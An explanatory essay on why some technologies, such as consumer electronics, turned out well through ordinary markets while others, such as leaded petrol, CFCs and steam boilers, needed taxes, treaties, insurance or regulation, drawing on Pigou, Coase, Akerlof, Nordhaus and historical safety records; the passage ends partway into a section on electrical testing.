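# Technologies that turned out well by default and technologies that needed deliberate steering

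## What it means for a technology to turn out well by default

Some technologies spread through ordinary buying and selling and leave most people better off. Others do serious harm, or never appear at all, until a government, a company or a group of campaigners steps in. Televisions are an example of the first kind. American television prices have fallen by 98% since 1997, according to Our World in Data's *Explore updated data on how consumer prices have changed*, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics noted, when the fall had reached 94%, that quality was still improving. Leaded petrol is an example of the second. Refiners added a lead compound because it made engines run better, and drivers bought the fuel for that reason, but the exhaust put lead into the air that everyone breathed. Leaded petrol disappeared mainly because of laws, not competition among petrol companies.

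Televisions and leaded gasoline both satisfied their buyers, but they differed in how much of the benefit of a better product went to the buyer. A person choosing a television gets the picture and pays the bill, so a firm that makes a better set for less money wins the sale. A driver who paid extra for unleaded fuel would have gained almost nothing, because nearly all the lead that driver breathed came from other people's cars. Refiners couldn't earn much by making the air cleaner, because most of the benefit would have gone to people who hadn't paid for it.

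### Default and steering

A technology turns out well by default when the ordinary choices of buyers, sellers and users are enough to produce good results, with only general laws such as property, contract and liability. Steering is deliberate action, public or private, meant to change a technology's effects on society and not only to sell more of it.

The default includes rules that apply to every trade, because no market works without law. Steering is action aimed at one technology's effects. Even Friedrich Hayek, one of the firmest advocates of markets in the twentieth century, argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that competition needs a carefully designed legal framework and that no defensible system has a state that does nothing. A neighbour's lawsuit against a factory under ordinary nuisance law is part of the default, while a limit on lead in petrol is steering. Patent law is an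 awkward case because its purpose is to change what people invent, but it covers every field and so counts as part of the default.

This line is a convention, and Hayek might well have drawn it elsewhere. He thought a ban on certain poisonous substances was fully compatible with competition, as long as it bound all producers equally and the gains exceeded the costs. Such a ban could reasonably count as part of the "framework", but then a market that works well only because the poison is banned would count as a success of the market alone.

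Steering comes in three kinds. Creating means producing a technology that markets would not supply, as when a state funds research whose results nobody could sell. Correcting means removing harm from a technology already in use, such as by taking the lead out of petrol. Restraining means holding a technology back, as countries do when they ban human cloning. Correction usually meets the angriest opposition because it takes something away from firms that already have customers.

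### When a profitable product makes people poorer

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is neither the buyer nor the seller. The English economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, built his analysis on the gap it opens between what an investment yields to the investor and what it yields to society. In simplified form:

social value = private value + effects on others

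Suppose a can of paint stripper costs $6 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $10 to the buyer. Buyer and seller each gain $2, so the private value of the sale is $4. If the fumes do $7 of damage to people living nearby, the social value is $4 − $7 = −$3. Now suppose the firm could make a cleaner version for $8 that does only $1 of damage. Its private value is $2 and its social value is $1. Without intervention, the market sells the dirty version because its private value is higher.

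For private choice to serve everyone, its effects on others must be small enough, or similar enough across the options, that the option with the highest private value also has the highest social value. Hayek set a stricter condition, that an owner should benefit from everything useful his property does and suffer for all the damage it causes. He conceded that no legal arrangement can achieve this for factory smoke, deforestation and some methods of farming.

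An industry's air pollution can do more damage than the industry adds in value. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus combined emissions records, an air-quality model and health studies to estimate the monetary damage from each industry's air pollution. The damage exceeded value added for waste incineration, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas, and oil- and coal-fired power. For coal, it ranged from 0.8 to 5.6 times value added, depending on assumptions about carbon and health, so the lowest estimate was below value added. These results mean that the industries pollute more than they would if they had to pay for the damage, but the researchers warn against concluding that the industries should close.

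The losses that producers suffer when a new technology lowers prices should not be counted among its harms to third parties. When a cheaper television ruins the maker of a more expensive one, the ruined firm is an injured third party, but buyers benefit from the lower price. Pigou discussed this kind of loss using the examples of canals and railways, and gas and electric light. He argued that whatever the old producers lose through a fall in price, buyers gain, so the two cancel in the total. He thought it was a mistake for towns to hold up electric lighting to protect their gasworks. The gains and losses cancel only in total value, and the gas company is still worse off, but if losses like this were counted, almost every improvement would be considered a harm.

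### Taxes and bargains

Pigou proposed taxing harms that go uncharged and subsidizing benefits that go unpaid. In the version that later economists adopted, the tax equals the damage. With a tax of $7 on the dirty can and $1 on the clean one, the dirty can costs $13 to supply but is worth only $10, while the clean one costs $9, so the firm switches by itself. Officials don't need to know how to make a better paint stripper, but they do need to know how much damage each can does, which is often the hard part. Pigou's own examples included the British duty on petrol, which paid for the wear that cars caused to the roads.

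Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, thought this approach often gave the wrong answer. He came to the subject by studying the allocation of radio and television frequencies, where one station's signal interferes with another's. He argued that this sort of harm is reciprocal, since protecting a factory's neighbours harms the factory, and that what matters is which harm is more serious. In his best-known example, a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a farmer's crops each year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer gone, which the rancher gives up by keeping it. Either way, the rancher keeps the steer only if it is worth more than the damage, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

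That result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase himself called very unrealistic. People have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps it. A single neighbour who suffered all the fumes from the paint stripper would pay up to $6 per can for a switch to the clean version, which costs the buyer and seller only $2 between them. If the same damage is spread over 700 households, each loses about a cent per can, and nobody starts negotiating. Coase accepted that regulation could do better when smoke affects many people. He added that regulation has its own costs, that fallible officials under political pressure write the rules, and that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest option.

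The village of Cheshire, Ohio, came close to a real test of private bargaining over pollution. A neighbouring coal plant's pollution control system periodically released a blue haze of sulphuric acid over the village, and residents hired lawyers to sue or arrange a sale. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pollution Fears Power the Sale of Ohio Hamlet to Energy Company* that American Electric Power, which denied that the emissions were harmful, agreed to buy most of the village of 221 people. The sellers gave up their right to sue over later illness. About a dozen people refused to sell, including an 82-year-old who wanted $1 million for a property on which the company had offered $242,000. In *Selling Mayberry*, Siegelman and Parchomovsky (2004) found that the deal did not follow a simple Coasean bargain, even though the plant was worth far more than the town, and they used the community's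 close ties to explain why holdouts did not block it. A couple of hundred neighbours of one plant can therefore reach a settlement, with some luck and a credible lawsuit, but it is hard to see how everyone who breathed exhaust fumes could have reached one with everyone who drove.

### Goods nobody can charge for, and harms nobody can see

Bargaining also fails for some benefits that reach many people, because each person can enjoy them without paying. A public good, such as an intact ozone layer, is not used up when one person uses it, and it is hard to charge people for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of Bob and Sally, who would each get 100 from a radio station that costs 150 to build. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody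 builds the station, even though its total value of 200 is more than its cost.

Technology can change whether a good is public or private. Radio broadcasts were once a public good because anyone with a set could tune in, but digital technology now makes it possible to exclude listeners who do not pay. An invention can therefore turn something that needed public money into something a firm can sell. Law can also make a good private. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves.

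Markets can also go wrong when no bystander is harmed, if the seller knows something that the buyer does not. Suppose the paint stripper harms only the person using it, and buyers, unaware of this, believe a can is worth $10 when, counting the illness, it is worth $3. They pay $8 and lose $5, the seller gains $2, and the sale destroys $3, as before. A rival with a safe product that costs more to make cannot compete, because customers cannot tell the two cans apart. Hayek considered preventing fraud, including the exploitation of ignorance, a large and unfinished job for legislators.

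### Comparing with a world that did not happen

Anyone who credits a technology's success to the market or to regulation is making a claim about what would have happened without the intervention. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it, mainly in two ways.

One method is to compare places or dates. American rules that took lead out of road fuel exempted racing cars, and the stock-car organisation NASCAR kept using leaded fuel until 2007. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2021), in *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality*, used the switch as an experiment. According to the American Economic Association's summary, death rates in counties with racetracks dropped well below those in control counties after the switch. Rates in bordering counties also dropped, but by less, as one would expect if drifting lead was the cause. Hollingsworth and Rudik put the damage at more than $1,100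 for each gram of lead. The method assumes that death rates in the two sets of counties would otherwise have moved together. It measures how much harm the lead did, but not whether refiners would have dropped lead from road fuel anyway, and any verdict of "steered" depends on both.

The other way is to simulate what would have happened otherwise. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phased out CFCs and similar gases, which carry chlorine into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes several models of the atmosphere without the treaty, including one in which chlorine grows by 3% a year until 2065 and ozone loss becomes very large. Such estimates can also include indirect effects. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, a 2021 update from a United Nations panel, cites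 a simulation in which damage to plants leaves so much extra carbon dioxide in the air that the world warms by a further 0.5 to 1.0 °C this century, with large uncertainties.

Measurements can check part of this. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* compares simulated ultraviolet levels with readings from clean-air sites. Daily maximum levels stayed roughly constant for about twenty years, whereas without the treaty they would have risen by about 20% at middle latitudes since the early 1990s. That is good evidence for the atmospheric science. But measurements can't test the assumed 3%, which is a claim about what factories and their customers would have done. Someone who thinks companies would soon have abandoned CFCs without the treaty can accept the atmospheric science and still give the treaty less credit.

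### Rowing and steering

People also have assumptions about where the whole world will go if nobody intervenes. In *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares the world to a ship. Rowing means helping it reach its current destination faster, through science, technology and economic growth. Steering means looking ahead and navigating to a better destination. People who think the world is already heading somewhere good will want more rowing and find talk of steering a distraction, while those who expect danger will consider calls to row reckless, or a flattering story told by people who get rich from growth.

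Karnofsky's case for rowing is modest. He says it seems to have gone well for a couple of hundred years, though nobody quite knows why. He finds the record of steering unimpressive, with communism as an embarrassing example, and he knows of hardly any case in which people foresaw a particular development more than ten or twenty years away and successfully intervened. He still favours steering because he thinks climate change and advanced AI are easier to see coming than past dangers were. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay on how far people choose their future, reaches the compatible view that humans steer well at the scale of a building or a vaccination campaign and badly at the scale of international politics.

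He uses "steering" to mean something that requires foresight, which excludes most corrections, such as taking lead out of petrol, because they begin after the damage has started. A long list of successful corrections would therefore not refute him. Economists use the word in a third sense. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) mean guiding the direction of innovation, which in their model is worth more where social safety nets work badly.

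### Seven features to check in advance

Arguments about technology as a whole are hard to settle, but a single technology has more definite features to examine. Most of them follow from the economics above. The first five features in this list bear mainly on whether the default will fail, and the other two on how soon anyone will manage to respond.

- Who bears the harm. Injured customers stop buying, and injured strangers were never buying in the first place.
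- Whether buyers can see it. Competition rewards only the qualities that people can judge before they pay, or at least before they buy again.
- How long it takes to appear. After twenty years the evidence is stale, the firm may be gone, and much else may depend on the product.
- Whether it can be undone. A shop can take back a faulty television, but nobody can recall a gas from the upper atmosphere.
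- How many actors must agree. Coase's farmer and rancher need one conversation, while a shared atmosphere needs most of the world's governments.
- Whether a substitute exists and who profits from it. A company that owns the replacement has a reason to stop defending the original.
- Who controls the evidence. If only the seller measures the harm, the warning is likely to come late.

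## Consumer electronics and how competition passes benefits to buyers

Consumer electronics do well on most of those seven features. If a pair of headphones crackles, the buyer usually hears it within days and can return them to the shop. This doesn't require an international treaty. Rival makers sell substitutes, and the manufacturer can't suppress evidence of the fault because thousands of people own the product.

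### The buyer-feedback loop

Suppose the left side of a pair of headphones cuts out after a week. The owner returns them, complains in an online review and buys another brand next time. The maker loses that sale and some others, which gives it a reason to fix the fault. If a rival's headphones are better, customers switch to the rival, and other firms buy a pair, take it apart and copy it. Once several firms sell much the same thing, they have to compete on price. Lower prices bring in people who couldn't afford headphones before, so factories make more of them and learn with practice to make each pair for less, which means prices can drop again.

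Competition corrects faults only if buyers notice them. It does little about wiring that might start a fire in ten years, which is one reason independent laboratories test appliances for safety. A survey suggests that it also does little to make products last. *‘Fast Tech’ Fuels Growing E-Waste Concern* (2026) reports the survey, which was conducted for the WEEE Forum, an association of organisations that collect electronic waste on behalf of producers. It covered 10,245 adults in 12 European countries and asked about cheap gadgets such as USB adapters, mini fans and LED lights. Among buyers, 58% could recall one that they had used for six months or less, yet 61% were satisfied overall and only 8% were dissatisfied.

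Most of these buyers seem to have got roughly what they expected. Low price was a reason for 55% of them to buy, and 46% expected the product not to last as long as a more expensive one. But 80% said they would have paid more for a longer-lasting version of at least some of the gadgets. People can say this in a survey without having to spend the money. If it is even partly true, though, the problem is probably that shoppers can see a charger's price but not how long it will last, so makers compete harder on price than on durability.

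Copying matters as much as complaints do. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor, a tiny electronic switch and amplifier, in 1947. Sony, then a young Japanese company struggling to stay in business, was among the firms that paid for a licence to use it. By 1957 Sony had brought out a pocket transistor radio that sold more than 1.5 million units, according to *Fostering the diffusion of general purpose technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021).

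### Learning curves and falling prices

Economists describe the fall in production costs with a learning curve:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of units made so far, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so a b of 0.32 means a 20% drop per doubling and a b of 0.51 means a 30% drop. The costs of early transistors and chips fell by 20% to 30% per doubling, according to John Tilton's 1971 research, cited in Mowery's *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software*. After ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in cumulative output, a 20% rate leaves the cost at 11% of its starting level, and a 30% rate leaves it below 3%.

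Solar panels later followed a similar curve. However, the formula describes a correlation between output and cost. Cheaper products sell more, so falling costs are partly why output grows, and research can cut costs even when a factory's output stays the same.

Prices also fell. In 1954 a silicon transistor sold for $23.95 and a germanium one for $3.56, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Texas Instruments wanted to sell transistors for $2.50 and took until 1963 to do it. About forty years after the $23.95 transistor, a chip with a million transistors cost around $1,000, or a tenth of a cent per transistor. The price per transistor had fallen by a factor of about 24,000, and by more after adjusting for inflation.

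The official index that shows a 98% fall in American television prices since 1997 adjusts for quality. If this year's set has a bigger and sharper screen than last year's and sells for the same amount, statisticians record a price cut. The 98% figure therefore estimates how much less a buyer pays for the same quality, not how much the price of a typical set has fallen, and it depends on how statisticians value a better picture.

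### How much of the gain innovators keep

Falling costs don't help buyers if the seller has no rivals and can keep its price the same. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that American nonfarm innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He concluded that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The innovators' share includes only profit above a normal return on investment and risk, which he named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

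Nordhaus's model starts with a single invention, such as a process that cuts the cost of making a radio from $100 to $90 in an industry where competition had held the price at $100. If the innovator can keep 7% of the saving, it charges $90.70, earns an extra 70 cents per radio and leaves the buyer $9.30 better off. The innovator's share shrinks as rivals imitate the process, patents expire and better radios arrive. Nordhaus assumes it erodes at 20% a year, so 7% becomes about 2.6% after five years and 0.9% after ten.

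Nobody can observe that first 7% directly, so Nordhaus inferred it from profit margins. The more innovators keep of the value they create, the more margins should widen when productivity grows quickly. He compared margins with productivity growth in official data for the whole period, and eight versions of the calculation gave initial shares between 5.9% and 10.4%. He couldn't estimate both numbers at once from his data, so he chose the 20% to fit other research on how long owners keep renewing their patents.

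The last step is to add up the two streams of money over time. The economy grows by 3% a year, which makes a given percentage saving worth more, and Nordhaus discounts future money at 10% a year. In present value, then, the benefit to society shrinks at 7% a year. The innovator's part shrinks at 27%, because erosion takes another 20. A stream that starts at 1 and shrinks continuously at a rate s adds up to 1/s, which gives:

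innovators' share = (0.07 ÷ 0.27) ÷ (1 ÷ 0.07) ≈ 1.8%

The first 0.07 is the initial share and the second is 10% minus 3%, so they match only by coincidence. The result is a little below the published 2.2%, but the gap seems to come from rounding. His eight estimates of the initial share average 8.3%, which gives 2.2% in the same formula. His own range is 1.3% to 3.3%.

The estimate has a weakness, because profits and productivity both rise in booms, even without innovation. When Nordhaus tried to estimate margins year by year, the results made no sense. He attributed this to the business cycle and dropped that version. Averaging over ten years, which smooths out much of the cycle, put the initial share at 9% to 10%. Even if his overall estimate was five times too low, innovators would have kept only about a ninth of the gains.

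In Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate, a company that earns an ordinary return on an enormous research budget counts as having kept nothing. The estimate is also an average over very different industries. Nordhaus thought that drug companies keep a substantial part of the value of new products, while farming had fast productivity growth without high profits. His data stop in 2001, before smartphones and most of today's large internet platforms. The calculation excludes harm to outsiders, so an additive that made good fuel cheaper to produce would appear as a gain even if the exhaust harmed people. Nordhaus shows that sellers didn't keep most of the measured benefit, but not that the benefit exceeded the damage.

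When innovators keep only a small share of the benefits, some worthwhile inventions will never earn back their investment, so private firms won't develop them. This raises the question of whether electronics got started by default.

### The first customer for the chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby built one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce at Fairchild Semiconductor soon worked out a practical way to manufacture them. Early chips were hard to sell because they were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. Few customers outside the military and the space programme cared enough about saving space and power to pay that much. The guidance computers for the Apollo moon missions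 used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each. By 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest user.

Yearly figures from History of Computer Communications show how completely the early market depended on the US government. The last column is the remainder.

| Year | All chip shipments ($ million) | To the US government ($ million) | Government share | To everyone else ($ million) |
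|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 6 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 22 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 70 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 130 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 197 |

Government purchases of chips rose every year, but their share fell because other buyers went from buying nothing to buying $197 million worth. The shares for the middle years are less certain than they appear in the table, since Mowery prints another series that also begins at 100% but puts the government's share at 55% in 1965 and 10% in 1978. Computers and industrial equipment took three quarters of chips in 1978, while consumer products took 15%, up from 1% in 1965, so households did not replace the Pentagon, at least not directly.

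Taxpayer-funded military orders gave manufacturers the production experience to lower their costs, until chips were cheap enough for commercial customers. The orders also spread know-how. The armed forces didn't want a missile to depend on one factory, so they required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another American firm that could make an identical part. To comply, competitors had to exchange designs and explain their production methods to each other, so the purchasing contracts in effect required the copying step of the feedback loop.

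### Opening Bell's patents

The other intervention was a lawsuit the US government filed in 1949 to break up the Bell System, which ran most American telephone lines, made its own equipment and owned Bell Labs. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied for the company, and the case ended in 1956 with a consent decree (a court-enforceable settlement) that left Bell intact. In return, Bell had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

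Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, tested whether this helped other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents that the decree didn't touch. These belonged to other owners and matched the Bell patents in publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949.

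Until 1954 the two groups of patents gained citations at the same rate. Bell's pulled ahead in 1955, by which time free or cheap licences looked likely, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over five years the decree raised citations by 17%, or about a thousand. Start-ups and individual inventors cited Bell's patents 32% more, while large old companies cited them only about 6% more. Companies that gained nothing from the decree didn't start citing Bell more, which is some evidence that Bell's patents hadn't simply become more interesting for other reasons.

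All of the increase came outside telecommunications, even though the lawsuit was about telephone equipment. Bell's local telephone companies still refused to connect any telephone that Bell hadn't made, so a rival with free access to the patents had hardly any buyers to sell to or learn from.

The decree came too late to explain the rise of the chip industry. Bell had begun licensing the transistor in 1952, for a standard fee of $25,000 that included training. Kilby got his start with transistors at one of Bell's ten-day courses. Nagler and colleagues found that patents building on the transistor jumped after licensing began, and that making the licences free in 1956 produced no further increase. A standard offer open to anyone seems to have mattered more than the price.

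The lawsuit may still deserve some credit. Some historians see the 1952 licences as an attempt to placate the government while the case was pending, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the suit allowed an independent chip industry to get going. Engineers at Bell Labs also had a commercial motive, since Bell would benefit if outsiders improved the transistor. Citation counts can't separate these motives, and they don't measure changes in retail prices.

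### Did the state create the industry?

Without government support, chips might have been too expensive for commercial buyers for years longer. The government had paid for trial production lines for transistors by 1953, and later, for two years, it bought nearly every chip made. Its purchasing rules also spread designs among competitors.

But the state was mostly a customer. Little of Kilby's work on the chip had military funding. Texas Instruments spent its own money in the hope of winning military orders, and it had commercial sales in mind from the beginning. Mowery also reports that federal money paid for nearly 25% of the semiconductor industry's research in the late 1950s, and companies paid for the rest. Newer firms made 63% of sales in 1959 but received only 22% of federal research contracts.

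The government's influence shrank as other customers arrived. By the 1970s military chips often lagged behind commercial ones. In 1980 the Defense Department started a programme to catch up, which was planned to take six years and cost just over $200 million. It took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its objectives.

Under the definitions used here, the antitrust suit belongs to the default, because competition law applies to every trade. The chip purchases are harder to classify, because officials wanted to guide missiles and land on the moon, not to make household electronics cheap. The trial production lines and the second-source rule come closer to the creating kind of steering, since they were meant to build up an industry. Chips would probably have reached ordinary computers without any of this, but later, and it is hard to say by how many years. "By default" fairly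 describes how the gains spread from the late 1960s onwards, when commercial buyers decided which products survived, but not how the chip found its first customers.

### What buyers never had a reason to fix

Competition improved devices for their owners, but not how they were disposed of. The world produced 62 million tonnes of electronic waste in 2022, up 82% from 2010, according to the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2024). Only 22.3% of it was documented as properly collected and recycled. ITU expects 82 million tonnes in 2030 and a recycling rate of 20%. These totals cover anything with a plug or a battery, including washing machines and solar panels, and weight is only a rough guide to harm. But the waste contains mercury and other toxic substances, and rich countries sent an estimated 3.3 million tonnes of it to poorer ones through uncontrolled channels in 2022.

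The metals in this electronic waste were worth $91 billion, so people recycle it for profit, often by hand and without protection. Scrap dealers can sell the copper, but nobody pays them to keep mercury out of the soil. ITU judges that in poorer countries without proper facilities, the damage to health and the environment largely cancels the value of the recovered materials and may exceed it. It estimates that if countries raised the collection and recycling rate to 60% by 2030, the benefits would exceed the costs by more than $38 billion.

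Batteries add to the problem. UNITAR (2026), the United Nations training and research institute, counted 15.6 million tonnes of spent batteries in 2024, including those from electric vehicles, and found no record of proper treatment for 43% of them.

Governments have tried to correct this, mainly by making producers pay for collection. By 2023, 81 countries had laws on electronic waste, but only 46 had set collection targets. The European Union collects more than most places, but in 2024 it collected only 12.3 kg per person while companies put 32.4 kg of new equipment per person on the market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's growing tech demand fuels e-waste surge, but collection lags behind* (2026). That is 38%, down from 40% in 2015. The gap shows no sign of closing, although a growing market lowers this ratio even if people recycle faithfully, because equipment lasts for years.

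Buyers are unlikely to close the gap. In a survey for the WEEE Forum, only 21% thought cheap gadgets did more environmental harm than expensive ones, and 64% had no plans to buy fewer. The forum also complains that some online sellers never register with the national schemes and so never pay the recycling fees. It has an interest in those fees, which fund its members, but the problem it describes follows from ordinary price competition. A seller who skips the fee can undercut one who pays it, and the customer sees only the lower price.

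## Dangers the buyer cannot see: boilers, medicines and cars

Headphone makers fix a crackle because buyers hear it and switch brands. But a buyer can't see a boiler plate corroding from the inside, and a patient who recovers can't tell whether the medicine was the cause. When buyers can't judge quality, good products can disappear even though people would pay for them.

### How bad products drive out good ones

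Akerlof worked this out for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose the cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see quality, every car would sell, and the average sale would create $500 of value.

Buyers can't see it, so all the cars sell at one price. At $2,000 every owner is willing to sell, but the average car is then worth only $1,500 to a buyer, and nobody will pay $2,000 for it. If the price drops to $1,500, owners of the best cars keep them. The average car still on offer is worth $750 to its owner and $1,125 to a buyer, so $1,500 is too much as well. The same thing happens at any price p, because only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell:

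average value to a buyer = 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

Buyers would always pay a third more than the average car is worth to them, so nobody would trade. This total collapse depends on the numbers Akerlof chose for clarity. The market would survive if buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did.

Akerlof listed some ordinary remedies. A guarantee makes the seller pay for a bad car. A brand lets customers punish a seller by avoiding its products next time. A licence, such as a doctor's, shows buyers that somebody has checked. But guarantees and brands help only if the fault shows up while the customer can still connect it to the seller. Akerlof's seller also knows which cars are bad, whereas with many dangerous products nobody, including the maker, knows until somebody pays for a test.

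### Boilers and the companies that insured them

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to insurance records printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. A mill owner could not easily see scale or corrosion inside a boiler, and the people standing next to it were usually employees. Hartford Steam Boiler, the company that kept those records, says that earlier in the century most people had dismissed explosions as acts of God.

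Private boiler inspection began in Britain. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 104 recorded explosions and 209 deaths for the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s, although better record-keeping explains some of the increase. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers started an association to inspect members' boilers, which they hoped would also keep government inspectors out. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he thought insured owners would grow careless, a problem economists now call moral hazard.

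Owners wanted insurance anyway. Fressoz reports in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that the association never had more than about 2,000 boilers under its care in the 1860s. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to start an insurance company, which covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. Fairbairn's worry proved manageable, because a company that has to pay for explosions has a strong reason to prevent them. The new insurer charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 shillings for insurance. Premiums depended mainly on the boiler's age, so they reflected wear that an owner couldn't see in the metal.

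American insurers worked in much the same way. The first was Hartford, founded in 1866. In *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Fitch put the cost of inspection at about half of all premium income and warned that cutting it could raise claims by much more than it saved. He reprinted figures showing that inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects between 1906 and 1915, a little over a tenth of them dangerous.

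In the 1860s about 2 in every 10,000 insured British boilers exploded each year, against about 6 in 10,000 for British boilers as a whole. Bartrip gives good reasons not to credit inspectors with the whole gap. Careful owners were more likely to buy insurance. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but couldn't shut the boiler down, and some owners kept using theirs. In 1870 fewer than a fifth of British boilers were under independent inspection.

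Fressoz thinks coverage reached about half by the 1880s, and he gives the insurers more credit. Explosions fell from 66 in 1870 to 38 in 1885, while the number of boilers grew. But manufacturers also began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865, and nobody has separated the two effects. Inspection probably helped, but less than the threefold gap suggests.

Comparing countries helps a little. These are Fressoz's figures for the yearly risk per 10,000 boilers between 1882 and 1892.

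| Country | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The British rates are approximate, since nobody took a census of British boilers. Still, Britain and France are close on explosions despite having started from opposite policies. France had regulated boilers since 1823, when it had only a couple of hundred steam engines. From 1828 it required a minimum thickness of metal:

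t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness, d the boiler's diameter and n its working pressure in atmospheres. The rule produced thick boilers but didn't stop them wearing out. French state engineers inspected only the outside, once a year, while British insurers visited up to five times a year and looked inside once. France dropped the thickness rule in 1865, and French boiler owners then formed inspection associations on the Manchester model. Regular inspection seems to have mattered more than whether the inspector worked for the state.

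The United States also had private insurance, but its boilers were four times as likely to explode as British ones. Fressoz says that Hartford failed to attract enough customers, and that many American boilers were cheap machines in remote sawmills. Woodworking mills had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880.

Weak liability law made the problem worse, at least in Britain, where the evidence is clearest. For much of the century an injured worker could rarely win damages unless the employer had been personally negligent. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Insurers could price only the harm that the law made somebody pay for, so an owner who owed nothing for dead employees needed to insure only the machinery and the building. Hartford's early policies covered only that property. Later ones also covered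 deaths and injuries, and Fitch noted that new compensation laws were raising the amounts at stake.

### What boiler laws added

American steamboats are the best test of what legally required inspection could add. Congress first required it in 1838, but an inspector's only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, and the law set no criteria for passing. In 1852 Congress had the government pay inspectors, required engineers to be licensed, and required each boiler to withstand one and a half times its working pressure in a yearly test.

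Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated explosions per mile travelled on the western rivers. The 1838 law had no detectable effect. After the 1852 law there were about 63% fewer explosions than the earlier trend predicted, though the rate had already fallen by more than four fifths between the mid-1820s and 1850 through better machinery and practice. Explosions were less than a quarter of the predicted rate in 1853 but more than half of it in 1860, so part of the law's effect was to make improvements happen sooner. Some of the reduction may also be due to a new pump, which came into wide use just before 1852 and kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat was docked.

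On land, private standards came before public ones. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* dates Hartford's standards to 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association later adopted them. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts set up a board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908, according to *140 Years and Counting* by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a code that any state could use, and published the code in 1915.

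Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Even so, 49 states and every Canadian province eventually wrote parts of the code into law. Washington State's law took effect only in 1952, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Celebrate the 75th Anniversary of Boiler Law in Washington*.

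Insurers and engineers therefore supplied most of the knowledge, and the law extended it to owners who would never have bought a policy. Railways, for example, mostly left their locomotive boilers uninsured, and Fitch described the accident record as excessively heavy. Federal rules on the design and inspection of these boilers had come in a few years before he wrote, and he reported a noticeable drop in explosions over the latest year or two.

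### Testing electrical goods

Fire insurers did for electrical wiring what boiler insurers had done for steam. Before the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, they considered refusing to cover the fairgrounds, where builders had run miles of untried wiring close to walls of jute and plaster. According to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2016), the insurers brought in a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring, and then agreed to cover the fair. Merrill had earlier proposed a system for testing electrical equipment before sale, but his employers in Boston had turned him down.

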